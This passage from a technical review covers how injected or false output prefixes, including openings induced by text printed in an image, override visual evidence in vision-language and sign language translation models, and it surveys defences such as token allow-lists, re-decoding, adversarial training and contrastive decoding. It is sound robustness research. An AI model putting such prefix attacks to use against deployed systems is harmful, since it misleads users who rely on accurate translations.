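| | Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
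| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | Instruct | 63.3 | 29.0 | 34.3 |
| | Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | Instruct | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| | Thinking | 69.8 | 27.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruct | 48.6 | 29.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Thinking | 50.4 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | Thinking | 56.8 | 27.5 | 29.3 |

These figures measure accuracy, not how often a model detected the swap, since a model could notice the new image and still miscalculate. They also do not separate answers that were correct for the first image from other wrong answers, so they give no exact rate of content override. But the models could usually answer the question about the second image when they saw it alone, so the earlier reasoning is the most likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

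Across the six models with both an instruct and a thinking version, the instruct versions fell by an average of 24 points and the thinking versions by 50. Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable, which is true of the larger Qwen3-VL models but not of the others. Greater size did not help the thinking models, but among the Qwen3-VL instruct models, the smallest fell the most.

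The difference between instruct and thinking models may come from the length of the reasoning rather than the training itself. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning. For the largest thinking model, accuracy fell from 88.8 per cent with no earlier reasoning to 34.1 per cent with all of it. A further test could separate the two causes by giving each model the other's text. If both versions of a model did equally badly after the same text, length and content would explain the gap.

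The problem almost disappeared for that model when the user asked it, in a new turn, to check the image again. Its accuracy rose from 34.1 to 85.4 per cent, although the false reasoning and the replacement image stayed the same. The 8B thinking model's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 67.5 per cent.

The model could therefore use the visual information despite the earlier false text. That text no longer began the current answer, and the request to look again came from the user, but this comparison alone does not show which change mattered more. It does suggest that tests with false text in an earlier turn can underestimate the effect of a forced prefix.

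Attention to the image also rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own "let me check". To test whether this mattered, Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image after the swap, without adding a user turn. Accuracy rose from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent for the 8B thinking model and from 46.6 to 54.5 per cent for the instruct version. Low attention to the image was therefore one cause of the errors, but both models remained well below their normal accuracy.

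### Does resistance come from the language decoder?

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) locate resistance to altered images in the language decoder. They made small changes to 200 photographs to push Qwen2.5-VL-7B toward the caption "A coconut." They then tracked the rank of "coconut" through the network, with rank 1 being the most probable of 152,064 tokens.

The table compares each altered image with its original. A negative number means that "coconut" moved closer to the top.

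| Group | Images | Change on entering the language model | Change at its last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible: attack on the encoder succeeded and the word appeared | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Gap: attack on the encoder succeeded but the word did not appear | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant: attack on the encoder did not reach the success threshold | 153, of which 50 measured | −3,619 | +1,580 |

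In the resistant group, the altered image initially made "coconut" more likely, but the later layers of the language model reversed this, beginning around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder is affected about equally in all images and that the decoder then amplifies or suppresses the false signal.

The numbers support suppression better than amplification. In the susceptible group, the shift toward "coconut" shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754 between the two measurements. The way the researchers formed the groups also weakens the conclusion about the encoder. They classified an image as resistant when the first stage of the attack, which targeted only the encoder, fell short of a set threshold, so the two groups differed at the encoder stage by definition.

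One of their measurements resembles injecting a prefix. When they forced the first word to be "A", the rank of "coconut" as the next word was 3,488 for all 200 images, both original and altered. They interpret this as a fixed limit that no permitted change to the image can overcome. If so, a single forced word would make the image irrelevant to this part of the prediction.

This result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. Photographs of birds, trucks and beds should change the rank of "coconut" at least slightly, so an identical rank suggests that the calculation may not have used the image. The rank also conflicts with the paper's report that the loss for the target caption fell to near zero when the model received the correct preceding words. A token at rank 3,488 cannot have a probability above 1 in 3,488, so its loss is at least about 8.2, and the average over the caption's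 three tokens is at least 2.7.

The experiment covers one model and one caption, and it mostly tests altered pixels rather than prefixes. A better test of the decoder's role would copy internal states from a run with the original image into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time. If replacing the states at layers 15 to 18 changed the answer, that would show that those layers have a causal role. The researchers could not do this with their software.

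### What a text-trained decoder can use

A model can fail to report something even though the information reaches its language decoder. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, studies this with five models that process images or speech. For a property $S$, such as the number of objects in a picture, the paper defines an accessibility gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{access}}=I(Z;S)-\mathrm{GMI}(S\mid q)$$

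Here $I(Z;S)$ is the information about $S$ in the internal vectors $Z$, and $\mathrm{GMI}(S\mid q)$ is the part the decoder can extract with its fixed way of assigning probabilities, $q$. The gap between the two is large when the information is present but the decoder has not learned to use it.

The clearest example concerns speech. Ultravox, a language model that accepts audio, correctly identified the speaker's emotion in 17.3 per cent of recordings, about the rate expected from guessing among six emotions. But a simple classifier trained on Ultravox's internal vectors reached 55.7 per cent. After Billa fine-tuned the language model on emotion recognition, without changing the audio encoder, Ultravox was right 61.8 per cent of the time.

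For images, Billa compared two Prismatic models that differ only in their visual encoder: SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, or DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In both models, a classifier identified the number of objects more accurately from the language model's output vectors than from its input vectors, but the gain was larger with SigLIP (8.2 per cent) than with DINOv2 (3.4 per cent). With DINOv2, removing the directions in which image vectors vary much more than text vectors improved the model's predictions, lowering its loss by 11.1 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions lowered the loss by 5.1 per cent, so part of the improvement did not depend on which directions were removed.

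Billa takes the Prismatic comparison as evidence that the decoder's training is the cause, but only the encoder changed, so the comparison shows more directly that the choice of encoder matters. The speech experiment is better evidence about the decoder because it changed only the decoder. The effects for images were also modest compared with those for speech.

Glosses are written words, so they may also help by training the encoder to produce vectors that a language model can use easily. SpaMo's results are compatible with this. It scored 21.11 on BLEU-4 with only CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and 8.36 with only VideoMAE, which had no text in its training. But the two encoders also differ in other ways, since CLIP processes single frames and VideoMAE processes short clips.

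No one injected a prefix in these experiments, but prefix injection would suit the Alpine forecast. A tester could also train a simple classifier to tell night from day using SpaMo's visual vectors, then run it on night-time forecasts for which the model wrote "am tag" or "nachmittagsstunden". If the classifier usually labelled these as night, the information was available to the decoder, which failed to use it. If the classifier could not tell night from day, the problem would be on the visual side, and changing the decoder alone would not correct the translation.

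## Making a model more resistant

Most of the available countermeasures come from studies of related problems, such as invented objects in captions and questions with false premises. None of the studies behind them injects an opening into a sign language translation. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closest in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, where they start a model's reasoning about a picture with a false statement and let it continue.

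### Checking the supplied text

The simplest defence is to keep a false prefix from reaching the decoder. A sign language translation service rarely needs users to supply the start of the output, so its software can set the start token and language token itself and reject any request that supplies more output tokens. A document reader such as Nemotron-Parse needs its task tokens, but only a few combinations are valid, so the software can reject all others. A list of permitted tokens is safer than a list of forbidden phrases, because a false prefix such as "ab den" (from the) can look harmless.

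The software should also log the exact tokens the decoder received, because an injected "am tag" (during the day) looks the same in the finished text as one the model generated. A log would also expose ordinary faults, such as a wrong language code in a configuration file.

If a service has to accept decoder prefixes, it can decode the same video again without one and compare the claims. If the first output describes the rain easing during the day and the second describes it easing at night, a person should check the video, because the output without the prefix can also be wrong. The second decoding takes extra time, but the visual encoder only has to run once.

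Nobody appears to have measured how well these checks work in practice. Blocking prefixes needs little evidence to justify it, though, because a prefix that never reaches the decoder can't affect it.

These checks don't stop an attacker from inducing a prefix through the image. In the attacks by Chen and colleagues, the model generates the opening itself, so the log would contain only the permitted start tokens. A clean run doesn't help either, because the printed instruction is still in the image.

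A service could mask any text in the image and decode again, or check whether the response starts with words printed in the image. Both methods work better for photographs than for documents, where copying the printed words is often correct.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Minimum risk training addresses exposure bias, the weakness that comes from training a model only on correct preceding words. Wang and Sennrich tested it on text translation in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). In the experiment by Voita and colleagues, models trained with this method relied more on the source after random prefixes.

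For each source sentence $x$, the model samples a small set $S(x)$ of its own translations, four in this study. Training then minimises their average error:

$$R=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)}\tilde p(\tilde y\mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the model's probability for a sample, rescaled within the set, and $\Delta$ is the sample's BLEU-based error against the reference $y$. A sample that goes wrong early and stays wrong has a high error, so training makes it less likely. The model therefore learns from prefixes it produced itself.

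Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on four other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers judged whether each translation was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The table gives the percentage of such hallucinations at three beam widths. Label smoothing is a common training adjustment that makes a model less certain of its predictions.

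| Training | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Standard with label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in every comparison, but about a quarter or more of the translations were still unrelated to their source. On new medical text, where only 1 to 2 per cent of the standard models' translations were hallucinations, the training did not consistently improve BLEU. If the same holds for sign language, the usual PHOENIX-2014T test might show no benefit even when the method helps with unfamiliar signers.

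Wang and Sennrich also ran an analysis that resembles prefix injection. They paired each source sentence with a random medical sentence of the right length and measured the probability of each word in that sentence given the words before it. The standard model gave the correct translation higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the next word of either sentence about the same probability.

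Minimum risk training widened this gap in favour of the correct translation. But the analysis scores fixed sentences, so it doesn't show how either model would continue after a few wrong words. The training samples also come from the model itself, so they will rarely include a prefix that it wouldn't generate.

### Training on false openings

A more direct approach is to put a false opening in the training data and teach the model to continue correctly. If $\tilde a_{1:k}$ is the false opening and $y$ a correct continuation, the loss for one example is

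$$L=-\sum_{t=k+1}^{U}\log p(y_t\mid x,\tilde a_{1:k},y_{k+1:t-1})$$

The sum starts after the opening, so the model never learns to write the false words itself.

Voita and colleagues describe a method for text translation that replaces 10 per cent of the tokens with random ones. They suggest that replacing tokens in the translation may be the simplest way to reduce exposure bias. But random tokens mostly produce nonsense, so a model could learn to recover from nonsense and still follow an injected prefix such as "am tag" ("during the day"), which is ordinary German.

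Training on plausible openings requires choosing a correct continuation for each one. Pasting the reference after "am tag" would teach a translation model to start a new sentence, as TwoStream-SLT usually did. Teaching it to continue grammatically requires new text, such as "und in der nacht lassen regen und schnee nach" (and at night the rain and snow ease). The training data should also include true openings, or the model may learn to ignore all openings.

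Zhao and colleagues trained vision-language models on this kind of material. They first tested five existing models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of giving the model text to imitate. For a picture of a lamp above a table, the false opening would say that the question is about whether the lamp is above the table and that the image shows it is not. The model then continues from that opening.

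Accuracy fell substantially with false openings and rose with true ones. A neutral opening, containing only a statement that the final answer should follow, changed accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons. Since the neutral opening also cut the reasoning short, the false openings probably reduced accuracy mainly through their content, not by interrupting the reasoning.

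In the training experiment described in the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a language model wrote true and false captions and reasoning openings for questions about counting and spatial relations. Adding misleading examples to the training improved robustness but did not stop the final answer from diverging from the reasoning. For example, a model might reason that a room has one curtain and then answer "two". When training also rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the answer, it became unstable and the model could settle on shortcuts, with limited gains in robustness.

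This is a serious limitation for captioning and translation, because those outputs have no separate final answer. A chatbot can still choose the right option even if it leaves false reasoning uncorrected, but a false statement left in a sign language translator's output is part of the translation.

*From Denoising to Refining* (2025) trains a diffusion model to correct its own drafts. The model describes a picture, a stronger model corrects the description, and the loss covers only the corrected segments. A diffusion model can revise words anywhere in the text, but a decoder that writes from left to right can't replace its opening, so it would need to learn to correct an error there later in the sentence.

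### Training against misleading questions

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) places misleading text between the image and the question. For example, a statement that bananas turn yellow as they ripen comes before a question about the colour of a green banana. The correct answer stays the same, so the model has to learn to use the picture instead of the hint. GPT-4o wrote such text for 160,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the researchers compared the resulting model with LLaVA-1.5 trained on the original data.

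The table shows the effect on ordinary captions. MMBench is a test of general ability, on which higher is better.

| Text added in training | Captions with a hallucinated object | Caption length | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 100 | 67.3 |
| Misleading, with a warning | 36.1% | 89 | 68.9 |
| Misleading, with a request to examine the image | 33.6% | 82 | 67.8 |
| Misleading, with no guidance | 32.3% | 78 | 66.5 |
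| Random, with an instruction to ignore it | 52.4% | 99 | 67.4 |

Relevant misleading text worked far better than random text, which supports using plausible false openings in training. Some of the improvement may come from shorter captions, which mention fewer objects to get wrong. But in the version with a warning, captions became only 11 per cent shorter, while the share with a hallucinated object fell by a third.

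The researchers use the version with a warning for their main results, because stronger misleading text led to shorter captions and lower general scores. Nobody warns a model about an injected prefix, so the version with no guidance is probably the better one to test. The method needs no extra computation when the model is in use. However, the researchers put all the misleading text in the input and did not test false text at the start of the output.

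Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, train models to reject false premises. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, uses pairs of responses to the same image and question, one better supported by the image ($y_w$) and one with a hallucination ($y_l$). It minimises

$$L=-w\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w-r_l)\big),\qquad r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

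Here $x$ is the image and question together, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The weight $w$ ranges from 1 to 3 and is larger when the two responses differ more clearly.

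The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on 20,000 such pairs. They then asked questions about plausible but absent objects, such as which logo was on a batter's cap when there was no cap. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 5.9 per cent of these false premises before training and 84.7 per cent afterwards. Qwen2-VL improved from 58.0 to 82.8 per cent. But LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in confirming objects that were present fell from 94.9 to 84.3 per cent.

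About a tenth of the training pairs contain something very similar to an injected prefix. To make the worse response in these pairs, the researchers replaced a sentence in the model's own description with an opening that describes an absent object as present, and the model completed the description. Training then made the whole response less likely, but it could do this just by making the false sentence less likely. That doesn't help when someone forces the sentence into the output.

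One could change this by starting both responses with the same false sentence and having only the better response correct it. The terms for the shared sentence then cancel in $r_w-r_l$, so training acts only on the continuation. This small change to an existing method could use the false openings that the researchers already generate.

Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy on questions that require the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3.5-4B that used 440 images for training and 100 for testing. The experiment used four ways of generating a question for each image and trained a separate version of the model on each kind of question. For every question, the model generated several answers, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the group's average. The reward depended on correctness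 and format.

Accuracy on the test images rose by 17 to 27 percentage points. On the hardest questions, which were written from the image alone, it rose from 21.5 to 39.3 per cent. On questions from other sources, the original model scored 40.9 per cent and the four trained versions scored between 48.6 and 58.4 per cent.

Singla and colleagues attribute the gains to less reliance on textual priors, but higher accuracy could also come from better reasoning. They acknowledge that part of the gain on the test images may come from learning the answer format. Giving the trained models false text would test more directly whether they resist it better. This test matters because Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy while making a model less robust to misleading text.

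### Giving the image more weight during decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the decoder chooses the next token and can leave the model's weights alone. It favours tokens that become more probable when the model has the image. With $x$ as the visual input, $c$ as the preceding words and $\alpha$ as the strength of the contrast, each candidate $y$ gets the score

$$s(y)=(1+\alpha)\log p(y\mid x,c)-\alpha\log p(y\mid c)$$

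In the earlier invented example, an injected prefix favours "afternoon" by 20 to 1 and the video favours "night" by 8 to 1. With $\alpha=1$, the rule squares each word's probability with the video and divides the result by that word's probability without the video.

| | Night | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the video | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| Probability with the video | 0.286 | 0.714 |
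| Squared, then divided by the first row | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Ordinary greedy decoding writes "afternoon", while the contrastive rule writes "night". Bayes' rule shows why:

$$e^{s(y)}\propto p(y\mid c)\,p(x\mid y,c)^{1+\alpha}$$

The rule counts the visual evidence twice and the language prior only once. To override the visual evidence, a prefix would have to favour "afternoon" by more than 64 to 1, instead of 8 to 1. The rule can't remove a false claim already in the prefix, such as "am tag", and it needs a second prediction at every step.

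The same doubling does harm when the visual evidence is mostly noise. Suppose the signing is blurred and the preceding words, this time true, favour "night" by 2 to 1, while the video by chance favours "afternoon" by 1.5 to 1. Ordinary decoding still prefers "night", by 1.33 to 1. The contrastive rule turns 1.5 into 2.25, so "afternoon" wins by 1.125 to 1, and the decoder replaces a correct word because of a random difference between two predictions.

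Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *IBD*, designed a version to avoid this failure. Their image-biased decoding compares the ordinary model's predictions with those of a copy that pays more attention to the image. The copy adds 2 to the attention scores of image tokens, which multiplies their weight by about 7.4 before normalisation. The decoder then takes the difference between the two predictions and adds a multiple of it to the ordinary one.

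On COCO captions, the correct word gained the most from the contrast in 70 to 79 per cent of cases when it was a content word, but in only 18 to 25 per cent when it was a function word such as "the". The contrast was also unreliable when the two predictions were almost identical. The correct word gained the most in only 3 to 10 per cent of those cases, compared with 76 to 86 per cent when the predictions differed most.

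Image-biased decoding therefore weakens the contrast when the predictions are similar or when the next token is probably a function word. It also excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, so that a tiny change can't lead it to choose an absurd word. The table gives the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. Visual contrastive decoding is an earlier method that compares the original image with a noisy copy.

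| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Visual contrastive decoding | Image-biased decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 30.0 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 15.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Shikra | 22.0 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 13.2 |

Without the adjustments for function words and similar predictions, the rate for LLaVA-1.5 was 18.0 per cent, close to ordinary beam search. Most of the benefit for that model therefore came from reducing the contrast selectively. The full method also includes a small set of learned inputs, which Zhu and colleagues trained on COCO captions. That training may give the method an advantage on a COCO test, but without the learned inputs the rate was still only 15.8 per cent.

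These results are for ordinary captions with no injected prefix. Results on false premises are less encouraging. Khayatan and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's rejection of false premises only from 5.9 to 7.7 per cent, and Qwen2-VL's from 58.0 to 58.4 per cent. They did not test image-biased decoding. If a false premise makes a model give nearly the same answer with and without a clear image, contrastive methods have little difference to amplify. An injected prefix could have the same effect.

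More attention to the image can also cause errors. When Zhu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo playing table tennis, the model called him a professional table tennis player. After they cropped out the racket, it called him a footballer.

### Flagging outputs for review

A system can also leave the output unchanged and send doubtful cases to a person. The reliability measure from Hamidullah and colleagues, applied mainly to the content words after the prefix, could identify these cases.

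A filter has to be quite accurate to save much work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations contain a content override, and a filter catches 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 950. A reviewer then has to check 135 translations, 95 of them false alarms, and the filter still misses 10 overrides. The real figures for injected outputs are unknown.

Review takes a lot of effort because the reviewer needs to know the sign language and watch the video, but it may be worthwhile where an error has serious consequences, for example in medical care.

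### Keeping useful prefixes

A model can easily resist false prefixes by ignoring every prefix, but many prefixes are useful. A document-reading model uses task tokens to select its output format. In interactive translation, a person types the first words and the model completes the sentence. Developers also supply the start of a chatbot's answer to keep it in a fixed format.

Khayatan and colleagues' results show how large this drawback can be. CP-Bench contains questions with false premises, which a model should reject, and questions with true ones, which it should accept. Antidote is an earlier training method of the same kind, and Khayatan and colleagues chose the settings for the tuned version themselves. The last column is the plain average of the two percentages.

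| Model and training | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 0.5 | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Antidote | 27.7 | 90.3 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Antidote, tuned | 78.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HalluVL-DPO | 73.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, original | 19.2 | 88.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, HalluVL-DPO | 75.0 | 69.6 | 72.3 |

A model that accepts every premise averages 50, as does one that rejects every premise. The original LLaVA-1.5 accepted almost every premise. After training, both models' averages rose by around 20 points or more, so their judgement improved. But both also started to reject more than a quarter of the true premises, which the rejection rate alone would not show.

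Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off without training the models. Adding "but I think" to a false opening improved the models' accuracy, but adding a similar disclaimer after a true opening reduced it. The disclaimers apparently made the models rely less on whatever came before them.

For injected prefixes, testers should therefore report two rates for each model. The first is the share of false prefixes after which the output has no content override. The second is the share of true prefixes that the model continues grammatically without losing accuracy compared with the clean run. If the time phrase was true, TwoStream-SLT's output "am tag tiefer luftdruck bestimmt unser wetter" would lower the second rate, because a person who had typed "am tag" would have to repair the sentence.

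The right balance between the two rates depends on the application. A service that never needs supplied openings can block them at the interface instead of retraining the model, unless someone could induce an opening through the image. An interactive translation tool must accept supplied openings, so its developers need a model that can use the video to tell true openings from false ones.
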